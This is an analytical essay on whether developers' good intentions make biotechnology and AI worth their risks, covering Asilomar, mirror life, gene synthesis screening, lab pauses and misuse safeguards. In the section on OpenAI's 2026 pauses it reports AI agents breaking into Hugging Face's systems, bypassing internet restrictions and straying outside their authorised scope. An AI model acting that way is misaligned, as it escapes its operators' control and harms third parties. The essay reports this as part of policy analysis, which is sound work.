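# Are developers' good intentions enough to make biotechnology and artificial intelligence worth their risks?

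## What would it mean for good intentions to be enough?

Biotechnology alters living things, or the molecules inside them, for practical purposes such as producing medicines and crops. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do tasks that people do by thinking, such as reading scans or writing software. Developers in both fields promise large benefits, but scientists, governments and some developers have warned that both technologies could contribute to a catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. Some people trust responsible scientists and firms to foresee and avoid the dangers, while others think that even a field full of decent people needs rules and checks from outside.

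Both technologies are dual-use, which means that the same knowledge, tool or material can serve beneficial and harmful ends. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, applies the term to both. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) argues that dual use involves more than telling good users from bad ones, because much of the harm from research is diffuse or unintended. One of its examples is digital contact tracing, which developers built during the COVID-19 pandemic to support public health but which raised worries about long-term surveillance.

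Whether developers mean well is a more pressing question for biotechnology and AI than for kitchen knives, which are also dual-use. Biotechnology and AI are general-purpose, so a developer cannot list in advance what people will do with them, and the harm could reach people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. Both also spread as information, since genetic sequences and trained AI models can be sent across borders in seconds. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes how the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s but largely failed because algorithms and code were so portable. He finds that bans tend to fail for "lightweight" technologies, which people can develop in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. Genetic sequences and finished AI models are lightweight, but biotechnology and AI are not entirely so, because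 somebody still has to grow the organism or pay for the computing power.

The two fields also overlap. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted at the start of CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, promised "nearly limitless potential in biology" from AI but also warned of new ways for malicious people to make pathogens. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes an ongoing debate over how much AI helps amateurs. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Answering questions is easier than doing the experiments, but lack of knowledge has been one of the obstacles to amateurs making pathogens.

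### Gene synthesis, gain-of-function research and AI models

Gene synthesis means making DNA to a written sequence. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on American DNA rules, explains that laboratories order sequences online or print them on a benchtop machine, and that chemists can now join the pieces into genes and even whole bacterial or viral genomes. Biologists use synthetic DNA every day in research. In 2002 a team used it to build poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this as a demonstration that the technology was dual-use. The main safeguard is gene synthesis screening, in which the DNA maker checks what sequence a customer has ordered and who the customer is.

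Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The disputed kind makes a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Scientists do this work to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare countermeasures for an outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models. Under California law, a frontier model must be general in its output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on broad data with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Operations used in later modifications such as fine-tuning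 count towards the total.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a request or close a user's account, but it can't do either to stop someone from using a downloaded copy. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

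### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

Arguments about good intentions often conflate several claims. One is that good intentions are necessary, because nothing else will keep the technology safe if developers don't care about safety. That is plausible for work that outsiders cannot easily watch, though a firm that cares only about profit may still behave safely if inspectors and courts make carelessness expensive. A weaker claim is that good intentions improve the odds, making catastrophe less likely than it would be with indifferent developers. Hardly anyone denies this. People disagree about whether good intentions are sufficient, meaning that the technology is safe enough whenever its developers mean well, with no help from anybody else.

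The DNA trade shows how good intentions can reduce risk without being enough. Private firms began to act against misuse after the poliovirus experiment. Epstein and colleagues report that by the mid-2000s these firms had developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily. Each company that screens makes a dangerous order harder to place. But some providers do not take part, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that a single lax supplier can give anyone a way around the screening. The article adds that a safeguard in this field can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically.

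It also matters whose intentions the claim covers. If it covers only developers who mean well, it leaves out the rest. If it covers every developer, it assumes they all mean well, which Sandberg thinks is unrealistic because large groups of people always contain some outliers.

In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sam Weiss Evans argued that American oversight of biology devotes most of its resources to research that officials already know to be worrying, leaving little for anything else. In his view, new dangers are therefore most likely to appear where nobody is looking. He blamed this on "the assumption that good intentions lead to good outcomes".

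His main example involves both technologies. Researchers at a US pharmaceutical company had spent years building AI models to predict whether a candidate drug would be toxic, so that chemists could avoid the toxic ones. When the organisers of a security conference asked them to speak about how someone might misuse such models, the researchers changed their system to search for more toxicity instead of less. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX and many new ones with a higher predicted potency than known chemical weapons. The exercise showed how little it took to turn a benign tool into a harmful one, although the molecules were untested computer predictions and it did not show that anyone could make them. Although the researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, they wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously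 struck us".

These people meant well and were good at their jobs, but they lacked a piece of information, which they got through a chance invitation. A safe outcome therefore requires more than good intentions. A developer also needs competence, because a laboratory can want to contain a virus and still get the procedure wrong. It needs information about what its work makes possible, and some control over what other people do with the results, which is often the hardest to obtain. *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, BlueDot Impact's guide for people entering the field, illustrates this last difficulty with the example of someone who builds a test of how far AI models can assist with misuse, in order to argue that governments should restrict the models. The builder understands the danger, but the test could still help bad actors.

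### When the benefits outweigh the risks

"Safe enough" needs a standard, and the usual one is that the benefits should outweigh the risks. In its standard form this compares expected values. Let *B* be the expected benefit of a technology. Let each possible harm *i* have a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and a size *h<sub>i</sub>*, in the same units as the benefit. The benefits outweigh the risks if

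*B* − (*p*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>*) > 0.

A rare harm can make up most of a product's total risk if it is large enough. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of ten million deaths, for example, counts for as much as a thousand certain deaths. A developer can therefore remove every common fault from a product and barely reduce its total risk. People also know least about the small probabilities, because there are few past cases to count, and if they estimate a probability at a tenth of its true value, they underestimate the expected harm by the same factor.

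Nicholas Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, describes multiplying size by likelihood as the conventional account of dual-use potential and objects that it neglects important social aspects of how people use science. The expected benefit can also be as hard to estimate as the harm, since research that prevents a pandemic would be worth an enormous amount. Still, the formula gives a precise meaning to the claim that good intentions are enough, which is that the result is positive when developers mean well, even with no outside control.

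Good intentions plainly lower some of the probabilities. A well-meaning scientist will not release a pathogen on purpose. But a well-meaning developer can still contribute to a catastrophe by four routes:

- Someone else may misuse the developer's product or findings, that is, do deliberate harm with them.
- Where any one of several well-meaning developers can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all, so that harmful actions happen too often (philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse).
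- Competition may push a developer to cut back on safety for fear that a less careful rival will get there first.
- An accident may cause harm that nobody intended, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory or an AI system acts outside the scope that its operators authorised.

### Four positions on who should control the risk

The first position is that self-governance is enough, meaning that scientists and firms should set their own rules, check their own compliance and deal with violations themselves. Its defenders argue that developers understand the technology best and can adapt faster than a legislature. Biologists cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. In AI, self-governance mostly takes the form of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no authority can enforce as such. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025)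 counted at least 12 companies with a published safety framework, more than double the number a year earlier. These frameworks set out which tests and precautions a company intends to apply as its models grow more capable.

Others want self-governance backed by law, in which developers still write their own safety plans but must publish them and answer for them. The leading example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which requires the largest developers to produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable public accountability. An analysis for the California Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

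Supporters of binding outside control want a body that the developer does not control to write the rules, inspect the work or impose liability. Such a body might do the testing itself or rely on third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's products or examine its safety practices. In biology, some of the support comes from industry. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA screening by law, although The Decoder notes that many providers already screen voluntarily. The AI executives were asking for rules on an industry other than their own, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that major American DNA makers have also endorsed legislation for the whole US market. Opponents of binding control worry about delay, lost research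 and regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the interests of the regulated firms.

The last position is that some things should not be built at all, whoever builds them and however carefully. The clearest official version is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ends federal funding for what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research. To meet the definition, research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it to evade vaccines or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms made of mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. The policy states that the potential benefits of such research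 do not outweigh the potential risks, and that nobody should do it "domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

Microbiologists have disputed that judgement. Allen Segal of ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness". He weighs benefit against risk, as the policy does, but puts a higher value on what a ban would lose. The prohibition is also narrower than it sounds. It does not bind privately funded laboratories that take no federal money, or cover purely computational work, even the design of novel biological agents, unless that work involves a foreign institution, person or country on a government list of concern. An equivalent position on AI would be that developers should never train or release certain models,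 whatever safeguards they promise.

Someone can believe that good intentions are not enough without favouring regulation. Sam Weiss Evans wrote that his proposal was no invitation for "more regulations and reporting". He asked instead for training that makes scientists think about security from the start of a project, reviewers from outside their own discipline, and a standing forum where academia, industry, government and civil society debate what counts as a threat. People can also take different positions on different kinds of research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) described American oversight of the life sciences as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, in which the type of experiment and the organism determine which of them applies.

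## What is the case for trusting scientists and firms to govern themselves?

The people who develop a technology are usually the first to see what could go wrong with it, and defenders of self-governance think those people are also best placed to decide how to respond. Biologists made this argument in the 1970s, when they wrote their own safety rules for a new kind of genetic experiment. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that they thought rules designed by scientists would be better informed than government regulation.

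Developers can also change their own rules quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, complain that governments sometimes regulate environmental hazards only after dramatic damage, and sometimes keep strict rules long after a risk has turned out to be minimal. They prefer guidelines that change as knowledge does.

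Careless developers also have a lot to lose. A laboratory that released a dangerous pathogen would face lawsuits and disgrace, and Grace lists the risk of legal liability among the factors that seemed to matter in the 1970s. This argument is weaker for the largest harms. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that no insurer could pay out after human extinction, and that the same may be true of many lesser catastrophes. Relying on legal liability also means accepting some outside control.

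Finally, most developers want to do good. Without rejecting regulation, Sundaram argues that people who treat it as the only kind of governance overlook how training, professional norms and research culture steer what scientists choose to do. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) admit that recent events, including safety incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves. But they argue from the history of recombinant DNA that scientists have done so for four decades, partly because of a genuine concern for public health.

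### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The next step was to put the combined DNA back into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that laboratory workers could pick up bacteria carrying tumour genes. Berg stopped because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

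By the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made such experiments far easier. Scientists who heard about the method at a conference that year voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten others published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than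 demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold back some worthwhile research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Boyer and Cohen also signed, although the letter delayed work that their own method had made possible.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine and Berg himself report that everyone observed it. Sundaram writes more cautiously that everyone did so as far as anyone can know.

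About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided that most of the research should resume under strict rules. But according to Grace, Cohen voted against the organisers' document, as did James Watson, who had signed the letter but changed his mind. The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement set out four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

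| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Ordinary practice in a clinical microbiology laboratory, such as lab coats, prompt disinfection and no eating or drinking |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that of the surroundings, and only microbes with a much reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
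| High | Air locks, changes of clothing, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested microbes |

The weakened microbes were the most original part of the scheme. A bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory is less dangerous even after someone makes a mistake, while walls and air locks depend on people following procedures. The statement also listed experiments that nobody should do with the facilities of the time, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

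In July 1976, the NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

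The feared hazards never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years with no documented hazard to public health. Biologists also learned that genes move between species in nature, which made the new organisms seem less alien than they had in 1974. The NIH relaxed its rules as this evidence came in, and by 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some were taught in good high schools. Meanwhile, the technique had produced hormones and vaccines and created an industry.

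### How much Asilomar proves

Asilomar shows that scientists can voluntarily stop promising work and agree on rules for restarting it. It is much weaker evidence that their rules would have prevented a catastrophe, because the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. If the research had been as dangerous as some feared, Grace suggests, better laboratory habits would have helped somewhat, but the weakened *E. coli* proved hardier than its designers believed. Grace gives the example of organisms that escape about once a month, with good procedures halving the chance. The procedures would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay disaster by only about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation.

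Grace also doubts whether the participants would have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse but still inconclusive. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation, and many thought it wrong to constrain science at all. However, they did ban a few experiments outright.

The agenda at Asilomar left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, called the result "a technical fix" because it treated recombinant DNA as a technical problem and excluded the purposes and possible abuses of the research. Sundaram adds that only one bioethicist attended. Berg and Singer answer that the organisers chose the agenda deliberately, because they had little time and the other applications were still speculative. That is a fair defence of a meeting that lasted a few days, but it means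 that Asilomar dealt with accidents in the laboratories of careful people and left misuse to others. Grace notes that one working group did warn about military applications and recommend an international treaty against them. This suggests that some participants knew that laboratory rules were not enough to prevent misuse.

Scientists and companies had reasons beyond goodwill to follow the rules. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and made compliance a condition of its money, so a researcher who ignored the guidelines could lose a grant. Companies had no such obligation but followed the guidelines anyway. Both groups also knew that legislators were considering stricter rules. Federal, state and local politicians proposed various legal controls in the 1970s. The National Library of Medicine states that none became law, but Grace records that the local council in Cambridge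 banned the research for a time and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The case is a mixed example of self-governance because scientists wrote the rules at Asilomar, but a public agency issued and enforced them under the threat of legislation.

### Mirror life

For decades Asilomar had no real successor. In 2016 Baskin and colleagues wrote that scientists had never repeated its openness to outsiders. In December 2024 a group of biologists asked their field to abandon one of its goals.

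Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria mostly work by fitting the shape of their target, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium. The scientists feared that such bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and repeatedly expose people, animals and plants to lethal infections, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

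Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life had been trying to create it. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, to design and build synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of four lead researchers on a major grant from the foundation for this work. She later became the lead author of the warning, which was published in the journal *Science* with a 299-page technical report. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, she recalls that there was no single moment when the group realised the danger. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the warning asked funders to commit to not supporting mirror life research and scientists to pause it while they discussed what to do.

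Scientists seem to have complied. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the co-authors do not believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for it. The co-authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has brought researchers together in Paris and Manchester. It has also asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the risks and benefits of the steps towards a mirror bacterium, and on possible rules for them. A further conference took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Formal policies have been slower to arrive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*, a forecasting question open until July 2026, treated it as uncertain whether any such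 funder would restrict the research by the end of 2030.

Governments have moved more cautiously than the scientists. The firmest step is probably the 2026 US ban on federal funding. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter of biosecurity groups, lists several softer measures. The British government committed to work towards identifying and reducing the risks. The World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published short explanations of the danger. An American and a Chinese NGO jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms.

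People who support the scientists' pause tend to see it as a first step. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders because these could lead to stronger government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call for work on legislation and treaties to start now because both take years. They also argue that the United States should commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are developing it.

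The pause has been easy so far. The scientists estimated in 2024 that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody gave up a working product. They did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains. No inspectorate checks the claim that the research has stopped. The danger is also uncertain, since a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system but be poor at infecting normal cells.

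In June 2026, two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, published a paper that applied a three-question test to mirror organisms and concluded that nobody should make them. They had developed the test for gain-of-function research, which they have long supported. In *More tedium to call out*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a persistent critic of that research, argues that the disputed kind fails the same test. Many virologists would dispute his answers, but the contrast is a reason for caution about using mirror life to show that insiders can judge their own field. Scientists may find it easier to give up an organism that nobody can make yet than a line of research that already supports laboratories and careers.

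### Restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

An attempt to repeat Asilomar for AI failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. Thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, but development continued as before. Since then, though, individual companies have held back some of their work even when this put them at some disadvantage.

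In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after AI agents it was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the newest models OpenAI was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

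A broader pause followed in September, when OpenAI said it would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the decision to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked it to incidents over the summer. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

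Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations outside OpenAI, published reports on the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI is not the only source for the reason for the first pause. But OpenAI ran the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra itself, and the public relies on the company to report when training stopped and restarted.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, saying it did so because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations could judge that skill by using the model. METR also tested an early version, but it measured how long a task the model could complete, so its results do not show whether Anthropic restricted access by the right amount.

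A company that delays a product loses sales and may fall behind its rivals, so these decisions are evidence that firms will sometimes put safety first. But a selfish firm might also make them if its agents had just attacked another company and it feared lawsuits. Defenders of self-governance can accept that, since they expect self-interest to help. Of OpenAI's two decisions, shelving the release is the better evidence, because the company found the reported fault in its own tests and not through harm to an outsider. Still, OpenAI shelved the release after a summer of public embarrassment, and it is hard to say what it would have done otherwise.

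### The race to the top

Restraint by one firm would matter more if it changed how others behave. Amodei argues that it can, through what he calls a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company shows that responsible practices are workable and market forces then push its rivals to copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz, examining the argument on his blog thezvi, quotes Amodei's account of how this works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he claims, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen the same happen with customers and the press.

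At least one recent case fits. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz welcomes both promises but reports that the access has fallen short, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Firms can therefore copy each other's promises faster than they carry them out. The recruitment story also rests on Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think the company likes to hear about, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

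Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to set an example there, and by competing it encourages everyone else to go faster. Some extra speed might be acceptable if the practices that other firms copy would make powerful AI safe. But Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", in which case the industry speeds up while adopting precautions that will not protect it. He also doubts that a company needs to be in front to have this influence, and notes that Amodei accepts that a firm can race to the top from second place. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but Mowshowitz finds the record mixed.

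Amodei has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants legislation that requires risk assessments and testing and leaves existing liability law intact.

### What the successes had in common

Self-governance has worked best where few people had to agree. The recombinant DNA moratorium needed only eleven signatures to start, and the signers included the method's inventors. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column about mirror life, lists five conditions behind that pause: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its position on developing it first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. The column argues that AI meets none of them. That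 may be too sweeping, since the author allows that narrower areas, such as AI systems that design biological agents on their own, could be closer to the mirror-life case.

The people who would cause the hazard also have to be able to see it. Berg could picture tumour genes in a colleague's gut, and the mirror-life group could work out from known biology why an immune system might fail. AI developers, however, disagree about what the worst outcome is and whether they could contain it. OpenAI first paused after its agents had done something nobody could dispute.

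Scientists lost little by waiting in both biological cases. The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed certain experiments for about seven months before the conference, and mirror bacteria were still years from being created. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work on later controversies, partly because so many involved economic self-interest. A frontier AI developer that paused for seven months would give its competitors that long to catch up.

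Somebody could also enforce the decision. The NIH could withhold grants for recombinant DNA research. Mirror life depends mainly on funders, who can block the work by refusing the large investments it would need over many years. An AI company controls its own staff and computers, so OpenAI could stop training its models, while the thousands of people who signed an open letter had no power to make it stop. But the company also decides when the danger has passed and training can resume, whereas biologists in the 1970s who wanted to restart their experiments had to satisfy the NIH.

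## Can a well-meaning developer prevent misuse by others?

A developer's good motives guide only its own actions. Its products and discoveries pass to people who have their own motives and about whom it usually knows very little. Paul Berg could stop his own experiment, and OpenAI could stop its own training run, but neither could decide what strangers would later do with a published method or a finished model.

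Misuse is harder to prevent when more people have access. A laboratory can get to know the dozen people who handle a dangerous virus, but a company that sells DNA or runs a chatbot deals mostly with strangers and wants as many customers as possible. A single malicious user may be enough to cause the worst harms. Developers also cannot take back a published method from people who have already read it.

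Suppose that 1.2 billion people use a chatbot every week and that one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, wants to cause mass death. Suppose also that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>1,200</sup>, or about 11%. If the chatbot doubled each person's chance, the total would rise to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a little help can matter when it reaches very many people.

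Biological attacks are rare. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. A religious commune in Oregon did succeed in 1984, when it contaminated salad bars with *Salmonella* and gave 751 people food poisoning, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025).

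Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people the intelligence to act on their motives. History gives some support to this fear. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. If so, the danger depends heavily on how much of that expertise AI can supply.

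### Horsepox, the toxicity model and the anthrax letters

In 2018 a team led from the University of Alberta reported that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. The team wanted a better smallpox vaccine. Critics said the work made it easier to believe that someone could recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980 and to which most people alive today have little or no immunity. The team's defenders could say that specialists had expected this to be possible since other scientists built poliovirus in 2002. But a successful demonstration removes doubt for everyone who reads about it, and the team could not limit its readers to people who wanted to make vaccines.

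In the 2022 drug-discovery study, researchers made their own toxicity model search for poisons, with no malicious user involved. This worked because a model that can identify poisons well enough to help people avoid them can also help people find them. The researchers' purpose was benign, but anyone else who obtained the model would have used it for their own purposes.

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to targets in the United States, killing five people and making 17 ill (Warmbrod, *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, 2023). The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academies review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the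 spores had come from.

If the FBI was right, the attacker worked for an institution meant to protect people from such attacks. He already had the training and the access, so a check designed to keep out strangers would not have stopped him. Warmbrod notes that American spending on biodefence then rose by billions of dollars, much of it for civilian work. That spending must also have increased the number of people who know how to handle dangerous organisms.

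### What developers can do

Biologists can limit misuse by vetting their staff, locking up materials and leaving sensitive details out of papers. DNA makers can voluntarily screen orders. But Warmbrod finds that authorities censor or restrict little research. One difficulty is that a paper has to contain enough detail for other scientists to check it.

AI developers have more options, because a company that runs a model on its own servers handles every request to it. The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This works best against people who ask openly and give up easily. It works less well when a request could have either a good or a bad purpose, because the model cannot identify the user or their purpose. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant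 to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards.

Many developers therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and intervene when the main model should not help. Anthropic relied heavily on them in June 2026, when it released the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. When a classifier detects a risky biology question, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model.

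Classifiers also block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a weaker model, because it preferred frustrating honest users for a while to delaying the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted, so professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for much of their research. The company explains that harmful and beneficial work often look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

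Tiered access is meant to reduce the burden that restrictions place on legitimate users. The developer gives most people a restricted version and offers fuller access to those whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic has a verification programme of this kind for life scientists. Tiered access lets honest specialists carry on working and protects against anonymous users, but it protects much less against a trusted insider, which is what the FBI believed Ivins to be.

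A developer can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group in northern Yemen used the company's models to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that it could run without Anthropic's models.

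The same publication covers five biology cases, which Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes as research that could aid weapons development. That is a weaker claim than saying anybody was building a weapon. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that some users had hidden the purpose of their work. These cases show that a company can catch some suspicious users, but not how many it missed.

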